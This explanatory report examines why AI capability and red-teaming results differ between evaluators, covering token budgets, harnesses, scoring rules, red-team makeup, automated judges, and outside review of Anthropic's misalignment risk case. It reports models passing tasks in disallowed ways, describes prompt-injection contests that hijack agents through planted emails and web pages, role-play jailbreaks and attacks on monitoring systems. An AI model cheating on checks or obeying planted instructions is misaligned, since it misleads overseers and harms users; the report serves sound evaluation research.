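Token limits affect hard tasks most, as UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, agents needed more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled human longer. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. A tight limit therefore has little effect on short tasks but stops agents before they finish long ones, which are usually the tasks that matter for a safety threshold.

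A larger token budget can substantially raise a capability estimate. On UK AISI's simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). On the short hacking tasks, UK AISI and the security firm Irregular found that models solved about 8% of tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens (*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*).

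In those tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, two teams that chose limits of 2.5 million and 10 million tokens, both normal in the field, would report scores about 11 points apart for the same model.

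The budget has an even greater effect on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. UK AISI estimated that the leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
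| Leading models, 80% time horizon | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| One recent frontier model, 80% time horizon | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |

The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. Over the past year of releases, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. An evaluator that kept its old limit would have measured slower progress, and might have led a government to think it had more time to prepare than it did.

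The token limit mostly affects the gaps between models' scores. A low limit lowers an older model's score a little and a newer model's score a lot, so adding the same number of points to every score can't correct for it. This difference between older and newer models also explains why the institutes' joint exercise in July 2025 found almost no benefit from doubling the limit. The models in that exercise tended to get stuck early, and UK AISI dates the change in behaviour to models released from about November 2025.

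More tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI suspects that extra tokens are most useful when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. METR's results suggest that the gains may not continue for all software tasks.

A larger token budget doesn't have to make each run expensive. In UK AISI's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. But an evaluator needs many tasks and several attempts at each, so the total cost adds up. A smaller organisation may have to choose between a few long runs and many short ones, and either choice will make its estimate less reliable.

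An evaluator can check whether its token limit was too low by plotting the success rate against the tokens used. If the curve was still rising when the runs stopped, the score is a lower bound. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar check, in which staff look at whether the model had enough tokens after each set of runs.

### Harness and model access

Two teams with the same budget may still use different harnesses, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which a model works on a task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing only the harness on SWE-Bench Verified shifted GPT-5's result by up to 11% and the result of Kimi K2 Thinking, an older Moonshot model, by up to 15%. No other choice in setting up the benchmark mattered as much.

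The harness matters most on long tasks because it determines what the model can remember and whether it can recover from a mistake. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so some harnesses use compaction, which replaces earlier work with a summary to let the model continue. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks with compaction than without. UK AISI also used compaction in its 50-million-token runs. Without it, a bigger budget might have helped much less, so budget and harness can't be treated as separate adjustments.

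The set-up matters less for simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond with one of OpenAI's open-weight models and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that harnesses had little effect on safety results on average but large effects in opposite directions in some cases. The study ran six models through four configurations on four safety benchmarks. The configuration explained 0.4% of the variation in results, and the choice of benchmark explained 19.3%. One harness splits a question into parts and hands them to several copies of the model. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this harness lowered the safety score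 of Anthropic's Opus by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8.

According to the study, much of the harness effect on other tests was accidental. When the harness split up the questions, it dropped the multiple-choice options, so the models answered in their own words. This change in format alone can alter a result. On BBQ, a test of social bias, models gave safe answers 83% of the time with multiple-choice questions and 99.2% with open-ended ones. An evaluator who saw only the final score could easily have mistaken a change in the question for a change in the model's behaviour. The study has one author, who used one of the six models to build the pipeline, but the main conclusions held without that model's data.

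The way an evaluator gets access to an open-weight model can also affect its score. Many companies host the same model, and Epoch AI got different scores from different hosts. Some hosts cut answers short, and others returned error messages, which Epoch AI counted as failures for this comparison. One host ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so the "low", "medium" and "high" versions all performed the same. These problems were worst for new models, which evaluators are in the greatest hurry to test.

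To guard against this with V4 Pro, CAISI ran the model on rented hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, then checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score. The check would have caught a badly broken installation, but it was less suited to catching a fault that appears only after hours of tool use, because GPQA-Diamond consists of single questions. UK AISI says it made no special effort to get the best from the open-weight models it tested and therefore probably underestimated them slightly.

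### Scoring: METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons show how much a capability estimate can depend on what counts as a success. METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, most of which human experts have also done while being timed. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

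Models sometimes pass a task's automatic check in a way the task did not allow. METR flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several people review them before deciding which to re-score. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers removed the successes they considered illegitimate (OpenAI). Time horizons on UK AISI's hacking tasks have doubled about every five months. If METR's tasks follow a similar trend, the re-scoring removed about five months of apparent progress.

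With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) published the result under three different rules.

| Treatment of disallowed successes | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not published |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. The two higher estimates also lie outside the confidence interval for the standard rule, because that interval doesn't account for the choice of rule.

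Each rule assumes something different about what the model would have done if it had followed the instructions. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it would have failed every time, which is probably too harsh, while counting them as successes assumes that it would always have succeeded, which is probably too generous. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. The suite has few tasks of that length, so very little data remained to fit the upper end of the curve. METR regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

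METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR's judgment therefore relied more on the developer's own evidence and did not depend on which scoring rule METR chose.

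Evaluators may also differ in which runs they find to re-score. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff review transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result and know of no disallowed success that has slipped through, but that their automated monitor may miss some attempts. If two evaluators apply the same strict rule, the one that detects a smaller share of violations will report the higher capability. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models break the rules, so the number of doubtful runs also depends partly on the evaluator.

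Ordinary mistakes can also change an estimate. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had affected its published time horizons. The error was in regularization, a mathematical constraint on the shape of its fitted curve. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can look for such errors.

### A set-up error at UK AISI

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported the first results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

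Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake in the network gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended. The models still had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence about moving through a network from the inside and weaker evidence about getting in from the outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

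GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, that would rule out a true success rate below about 78% with 95% confidence. But this figure applies to the network as UK AISI built it, with a misconfiguration that gave the model a head start in every run. Running the same test a hundred more times would not have removed that head start. A second team that built its own version from the same specification might have noticed the difference, which is one advantage of an independent re-test over a larger sample.

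A smaller counting choice affected GPT-6 Astra's score. The model solved the network in 11 of 12 runs, and an unrelated technical fault ended the other run early. UK AISI left that run out and reported success in every completed run. That is sensible, but an evaluator who counted the run as a failure would have reported 92%.

### Why most errors understate capability

Most set-up errors make models look less capable. Zero Energy and METR's disallowed successes are exceptions, because the errors made the models look more capable. For a model to solve a hard task, the model, tools, host and scoring script all have to work, and the token limit has to be high enough. If any of these conditions isn't met, the evaluator records a failure. A broken tool or a short budget is much less likely to produce a correct solution by accident.

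A success is usually stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. If one team finds that a model can complete a dangerous task and another finds that it can't, the first team has probably drawn out more of the model's ability. Thesis9 notes that UK AISI applied this reasoning to its own negative result, saying that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

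Averaging evaluation scores works well when errors are as likely to raise scores as to lower them. If most errors lower scores, the average will be too low, so a regulator who wants to know the most a model can do has reason to give more weight to the highest credible score.

The highest score, however, tends to be too high. Suppose three teams are equally good at eliciting a model's abilities, and their scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the three will be about 4 points too high on average. Contaminated questions, undetected rule-breaking and accidental extra access can also raise a score. Before relying on the top result, someone should read the transcripts of the runs that produced it and check that the successes were genuine.

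### Fixed set-ups for comparing models

If an evaluator compares two models using a harness carefully tuned for each, a gap between their scores may only reflect that one team spent longer on tuning. Epoch AI warns that tailoring a harness to each model also risks fitting the harness to the benchmark. It recommends a standard harness for comparing models and leading commercial products, such as Claude Code, for measuring the most a model can do.

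A fixed set-up can rank models well even when its estimates of their absolute capability are wrong. UK AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using 70 tasks and 2.5 million tokens, to allow comparison with its older results. It then repeated the measurement with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. The larger budget presumably raised scores, but by similar amounts for models of similar ability. CAISI also used the same agent and limits for every model on each benchmark.

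A comparison can stay fair but become less informative if a limit is too low for the newest models, because this shrinks the measured differences between them and older ones. METR handles the related problem of tests becoming outdated by re-running earlier models when it changes its tasks or software. This keeps the results comparable but takes time that evaluators often don't have before a release.

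It is also unclear whether a comparison should give models equal tokens or equal money. UK AISI gave Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro the same number of tokens, but at advertised prices a run of 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. With equal money, V4 Pro could have had about 70 runs for every one by Opus 4.5. Extra runs would not help a model that always got stuck at the same step, but they could make at least one success nearly certain for a model that succeeds one time in ten. An attacker is more likely to be short of money than of tokens, so a comparison based on tokens could understate the risk from the cheaper model.

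## Red teaming: who attacks, with what instructions, and who judges success

Red teaming results depend more on the evaluator than capability test results do, because red teamers must devise the attacks as well as set the test conditions. Someone must then judge whether each attack worked, and people often disagree. Two competent red teams can therefore try different attacks, find different weaknesses and judge the same response differently.

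### A few people do most of the attacking

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get chatbots to say harmful things. About 50 workers made about 80% of the attempts, and some workers were much more effective than others. Anthropic paid most workers per set of conversations, so some reused one fill-in-the-blank question many times to earn more.

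The comparison between Anthropic's models held up after the researchers adjusted for who had attacked. They had also assigned workers to models at random, so one model was unlikely to have faced much better attackers than another. But the overall success rate could still have been higher or lower with a different group of workers.

Recent competitions are just as lopsided. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails and web pages. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of both the 271,588 attempts and the 8,648 successes. They averaged roughly 150 successes each, compared with 2.5 for everyone else.

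Much of this gap came from persistence. If the 50 people with the most successes also made the most attempts, they made about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for the others, and succeeded no more often per attempt. Successes also rose roughly in proportion to attempts on every model. A team that works twice as long would probably report about twice as many successful attacks, so a raw count of successes depends as much on the team's effort as on the model.

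Skill seems to matter more when the defences are strong. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. Some players may have run out of time or interest. Still, the verdict on the last system would have depended more on who tested it than the verdict on the first, which almost any red team would have found weak.

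A competition can average out some of these differences because many people attack each model. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, most models faced 130 to 160 attackers. Third-party evaluators often use very small teams, such as the two people who spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. If an evaluator had picked two of the 464 contestants at random, there would have been about an 80% chance that neither was in the top 50. Professional evaluators choose their staff more carefully than that, but a two-person team's results still depend heavily on who is chosen.

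### What the instructions change

Red-teamers also differ in what they think the job is. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. The interviewees' professional backgrounds influenced whether they treated the work as open-ended exploration or as sorting a model's responses into categories. Written instructions could reduce these differences, but evaluators write very different instructions.

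*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some included worked examples of attacks or defined each type of harm in detail, while others left both to the attacker.

To measure the effect of these choices, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and loss of personal autonomy) at three levels of detail, from naming the general area to naming one specific harm. This gave 45 versions. An AI model wrote 100 attacks from each version, refined them with a standard automated method and tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Another model judged the responses, of which 20,812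 were usable.

| Feature of the instructions | Version | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| How narrowly they name the harm | General area | 18.3 |
| | Narrower category | 16.1 |
| | One specific harm | 17.3 |
| Length | Short | 18.0 |
| | Medium | 14.9 |
| | Long | 19.2 |
| Examples | Without | 14.4 |
| | With | 21.7 |
| Definition of harm | Without | 18.7 |
| | With | 15.1 |

Naming one specific harm in the instructions, rather than the narrower category, raised the attack success rate from 16.0% to 22.7% for psychological harm but lowered it from 18.9% to 15.3% for loss of autonomy. Attacks on one target model, GLM-5.2, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general but only about 5% of the time when they were more specific. Feffer and colleagues think explicit mentions of severe physical harm set off the model's safeguards.

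They also compared these effects with the differences between target models. A typical change of target model (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, which would raise a 17% success rate to about 21%. A typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds by about 1.24, which would raise the same rate to about 20%. The area of harm an evaluator chose to test therefore mattered nearly as much as the model it tested.

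Teams that look for different harms are answering different questions, so that part of the effect isn't evaluator variance. But two teams with the same brief can still choose different lengths, examples and definitions, and those choices were associated with gaps of about 4 to 7 percentage points.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Feffer and colleagues varied the area of harm and the level of detail themselves, but the examples and definitions came with the original instructions. Judging from the averages, only two of the five originals had examples. Any other difference between those two and the other three could also have raised the success rate. The ranking by length is shaky too, because long instructions did best in the raw figures but short ones did best after the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

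All the attackers were models following instructions written for people. Feffer and colleagues saw the same main patterns with a stronger attacker model, with higher success rates throughout. But language models can react to small changes in wording that a person would ignore, and people bring their own ideas, skim long documents and ask the organiser what a phrase means. The effect on a human red team could therefore be larger or smaller, and Feffer and colleagues describe their simulations as a reason to run studies with people, not a replacement for them.

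### How much two teams' findings overlap

Two teams with equal success rates may have found entirely different weaknesses. The best evidence on this comes from usability testing, in which specialists look for features of a product that confuse its users. *The Evaluator Effect* (2001), by Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen, reviewed 11 studies in which several people evaluated the same system with the same method. It measured agreement between two evaluators as the number of problems both found, divided by the number that at least one found. Average agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies.

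Rolf Molich and colleagues found that whole teams also differ in the problems they report. In one of their studies, published in 2004, nine teams independently evaluated the email service Hotmail. Together they reported 310 different problems, of which 232 (75%) appeared in only one team's report and none appeared in all nine. If Hotmail's owners had hired only one of these teams, they would have missed most of the problems the others found.

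Hertzum and Jacobsen traced the evaluator effect in usability evaluation to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. Red teaming often has all three. It also has a larger search space, because an attacker can type anything, while a website has a limited number of pages and buttons.

There is little direct evidence from AI, but it supports the same conclusion. Anthropic staff found they could get a model to produce harmful text by asking it to play a malevolent character. Ganguli and colleagues say that this type of attack did not appear among the crowdworkers' 38,961 attempts. The crowdworkers also never asked for harmful computer code, even though the models' training data included some code.

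In the contest with 464 participants, Dziemian and colleagues looked for reusable attack templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only minor changes. They found five, and four of the five each consisted entirely of one person's attacks. One of those four worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. The organisers might never have seen it without that contestant. However, they had grouped attacks by similarity of wording, and one person's attacks tend to resemble one another. Someone else may have had the same idea and phrased it differently.

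### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap between two teams' findings can also give a rough idea of how many problems both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. For example, they mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked. In red teaming, one team's findings are the marked fish and the other team's are the second catch.

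Suppose team A finds 20 problems and team B finds 15, with 5 in common. Team B found 5 of team A's 20, which suggests that it detects about a quarter of the problems. If its 15 findings are a quarter of the total, there are about 60 problems:

estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) / findings in common = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

Between them, the teams found 30 different problems (20 + 15 − 5), so about half remain unfound.

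With so few shared findings, chance alone makes this estimate very uncertain. A version of the formula designed for small samples gives a total of 55, with a 95% confidence interval from the 30 problems already found to about 83. The estimate is also sensitive to small decisions about the lists, such as whether "ignores its rules in long conversations" and "forgets earlier instructions" are the same problem, and whether each finding is a real problem.

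| Change to the example | Calculation | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 15 / 5 | 60 |
| Two of the five matches are really different problems | 20 × 15 / 3 | 100 |
| Two more pairs turn out to match | 20 × 15 / 7 | 43 |
| Each team's list has five false alarms, none of them shared | 15 × 10 / 5 | 30 |

The method also assumes that the teams work independently. If both start from the same published attacks, they will find many of the same problems, and the estimate will be too low. If they agree to cover different topics, as OpenAI's outside assessors largely have, their findings will overlap little, and the estimate will be too high. If they have no findings in common, the formula gives no estimate because it would divide by zero.

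A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes all problems are equally easy to find. Suppose a model has 16 easy problems and 200 hard ones. Team A finds 10 easy and 10 hard problems, while team B finds 8 easy and 7 hard. About five of the easy problems will be on both lists and probably none of the hard ones, which gives the same 20, 15 and 5 as before. The formula still gives 60, but the true total is 216. Differences in difficulty lower the estimate, so if the teams worked independently and their lists are accurate, 60 is better read as a minimum.

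The number of problems must also stay fixed between the two tests. If a developer repairs what team A found before team B starts, the two teams will find almost none of the same problems. A language model also may not have a countable number of weaknesses, since an attacker can reword one attack in endless ways. Evaluators could count broader types of weakness instead, but the total would then depend on how they defined the categories.

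Despite these problems, the calculation is useful as a warning. When two careful teams share few findings, a third will probably find new ones. An evaluator working alone can't make this comparison because it has no second list of findings.

### Judges who disagree about the same response

Human judges often disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate a sample of 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was only 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attackers' ratings raised it to 0.55.

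Most red teams now produce far too many responses for people to read, so a program or a model judges them. In the government institutes' joint exercises, such judges were usually more lenient than the human graders. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges. The simplest only checked for phrases that models use to refuse requests. Three were classifiers trained to recognise harmful text or successful attacks, and the other four used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with different prompts.

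Wan and colleagues used one type of attack to send 520 harmful requests to each of two Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, then gave all 1,040 responses to each of eight judges. One of the researchers also labelled them all by hand. The share of successful attacks on a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge. The judges all agreed that 918 of the attacks had failed and 10 had succeeded. They split over the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the researcher had labelled as successes.

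Two of the judges even disagreed about which model was safer.

| Judge | Llama 2: successful attacks (%) | Llama 3: successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 |

The HarmBench classifier and OpenAI's moderation tool both made most of their mistakes on Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that the human counted as successes, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human did not count as successes. Nearly all of these were refusals, most of them to requests about bombs and other weapons. The tool checks only the response, so it probably flagged the mention of a weapon even though the model had declined to help.

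This reversal was unusual. The other six judges, like the human, put the two models within about one percentage point of each other. Every judge also found a second attack at least 58 points more successful than the first. The choice of judge is therefore unlikely to reverse a large difference, but it could reverse a difference of a few points between two well-defended models.

Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of harm. One judge might count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, while another counts only text that could plausibly hurt someone. Only the first would count a joke written in answer to a request for fake news. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

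Even with the same judge and definition, the success rate can depend on the cutoff score. When one judge rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Another judge used a scale from 0 to 10, and its success rate hardly changed with the cutoff because it gave mostly 0s and 10s.

One person produced the human labels, so they are only a reference point. That person found some responses hard to judge, such as historical claims about an unfamiliar country. A second annotator might have labeled some of the 48 successes as failures.

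Commercial and open-source scanners, which attack a model automatically and report a success rate, have the same weakness. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested Garak, a widely used open-source scanner, on three models. They judged each response twice, once with Garak's own judges, which mostly look for keywords, and once with a language model. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, on more than half of responses in six categories, and on 97% in the worst category.

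Erez and colleagues then used a third judge, GPT-5.2, to check the other two. It agreed with the language-model judge on 89% of responses in the 22 categories and with Garak's judges on 72%, though in four categories the keyword checks came closer to GPT-5.2's verdicts. The remaining uncertainty was large enough to move some reported success rates by up to 33 percentage points in either direction.

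Their accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2 judging correctly. It agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200 responses, but the human was again a single researcher. Language models may also make some of the same mistakes as each other. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models, all now old, as judges. Each model compared two copies of a response, one with an apology added at the start. The harmful content was identical, so the two should have tied. Nine of the 11 tended to rate the version with the apology as safer, and one did so almost every time.

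Using a panel of judges helps only partly. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that combining several models made verdicts more reliable but did not remove the effect of superficial features like apologies. In Erez and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of three models was 88.1% accurate, slightly below the 89.3% of the best of the three.

### When attack success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions that together make comparing attack success rates meaningful. The two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must be an accurate measurement of its quantity (measurement validity).

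Studies often fail the first condition by giving attackers different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack got 392 tries at each harmful request and counted as successful if the best response succeeded. The established attack was judged on a single response. With 392 independent tries, an attack that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

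They also tried repeating harmful requests without any special attack. Given 50 tries each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once against one of the safer models from an earlier study. The best specialised attack in that study had reached 88%, though with a different judge. Much of that attack's success may therefore have come from the number of tries.

Competition results also depend on what the organisers count. The participants that Dziemian and colleagues studied could make several attempts before submitting one for judging. Their successes amount to 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. A developer who quoted the 0.5% and a critic who quoted the 35% would both be accurate.

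Comparing success rates across exercises can be misleading. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest on the same platform, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, with an overall success rate of 12.7%. That rate is a share of user sessions, so comparing it with the later contest's 3.2% of attempts would make AI agents seem to have become about four times as safe. The earlier contest's 62,000 successes come to about 3.4% of attempts, almost the same as in the later one. Even those figures don't show that nothing changed, because the later contest used different models and scenarios and usually required the agent's reply to give no sign of the attack.

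The second condition is met only if the test requests are harmful and the judge is accurate. In one set of supposedly harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found a question about how to use adult dating apps. Of ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they thought only one clearly did. A model that answered the others would get a bad safety score for behaving normally.

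The effect of a judge's errors follows from a short formula, in which the detection rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and the false-alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts:

expected reported rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe models and still make one look worse. Suppose half the attacks on each model truly succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time for both.

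| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's detection rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The reported rates in this example come from Chouldechova and colleagues, and the detection and false-alarm rates are those that produce the reported rates. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. A single overall accuracy figure for the judge would not show this gap, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge separately on each model's responses.

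False alarms matter most when real successes are rare, as they are for the best-defended models. If 1% of attacks truly succeed, a judge that catches 90% of them and has a false-alarm rate of only 3% will report a success rate of about 3.9%. More than three quarters of the successes it reports will be false. An evaluator that knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

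Here that gives (3.87 − 3) / (90 − 3), or 1%. But if the evaluator wrongly thought the false-alarm rate was 2%, it would get 2.1%, about twice the true figure. Estimating the error rates well takes a large sample of responses with trustworthy human labels. However, economists who study tax examiners have a method called detection-controlled estimation for cases where nobody has the right answers.

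### When differences between teams help

Many red teams want to find a failure so that the developer can fix it, rather than measure a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that their conditions don't apply to this work, which they compare to an existence proof in mathematics. One confirmed success shows that an attack is possible, however many other attempts failed.

Variety among red teams helps them find more of a model's weaknesses. If three teams each find 30% of the weaknesses, together they will find about 66% (1 − 0.7³) if their findings are independent, but only 30% if they all find the same ones. Teams chosen to complement one another could do better still. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for large and varied teams, drawing on three public exercises. These included a US pilot with 457 participants and an exercise in Singapore that looked for bias across nine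 countries and languages. A small team from one country would probably have missed some of the biases that local speakers could recognise.

A rare find can also be valuable for testing other models. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Averaging the teams' results would hide the contribution of a person who found an attack nobody else could.

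As in capability tests, finding nothing is weaker evidence than a success. If a model has three serious flaws and a team has a 30% chance of finding each one, the team will miss all three about a third of the time. A regulator who reads "we found no serious problems" needs to know who looked, for how long and with what instructions to tell whether the model is safe or the red team was weak.

Standard instructions make teams easier to compare but discourage them from looking in unexpected places. As with harnesses, an evaluator can handle comparison and exploration separately. To compare models, it can run a fixed set of attacks with a fixed number of tries and the same judge. To find new weaknesses, it can let several teams explore freely. The fixed set needs regular updates because developers can train their models to resist attacks they have seen.

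Results also vary when an evaluator repeats an attack, as they did when the institutes repeated hacking tasks. Dziemian and colleagues retried successful attacks on the same models and found that many failed.

Studying disagreement between judges takes less work because it requires no new attacks. Wan and colleagues suggest reporting results from more than one judge, along with the judges' prompts and cutoffs. This is possible only if the evaluator keeps the full transcripts. Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest with 464 participants, shared all its data with UK AISI and CAISI. Each could grade the same attacks in its own way, and comparing their verdicts would measure how much the two differ as judges.

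## Developers and outside reviewers reading the same evidence

Some evaluators review a developer's whole argument that a model is safe, including the test results, the description of safeguards and the reasoning that connects them, instead of scoring the model's answers. METR has done this several times for Anthropic, which publishes regular risk reports on its models.

Anthropic published one of these reports on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

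### Why METR agreed that misalignment risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its misalignment case from eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several are about the models' aims, and others about whether safeguards such as monitoring would stop a model that tried to cause harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave "low" as their best guess of the risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

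These different reasons could lead to very different conclusions about the next model. A rough formula for the risk is

risk = chance the model is able × chance it tries, if able × chance safeguards fail, if it tries

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer and a reviewer both put the risk at 0.1%.

| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model is able to cause a catastrophe | 10% | 0.5% |
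| It tries, if able | 5% | 40% |
| Safeguards fail, if it tries | 20% | 50% |
| Risk now | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk from a later model that is certainly able | 1% | 20% |

Comparing only the developer's and the reviewer's conclusions would show perfect agreement. Once a more capable model arrives, the reviewer's estimate is 20 times the developer's, although both have changed their minds only about what the model can do.

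METR based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its own work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version contained examples, withheld from the public, that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could still have decided that limited ability was the strongest part of the argument, because that claim is in the public text, but would have had less reason to doubt the monitoring.

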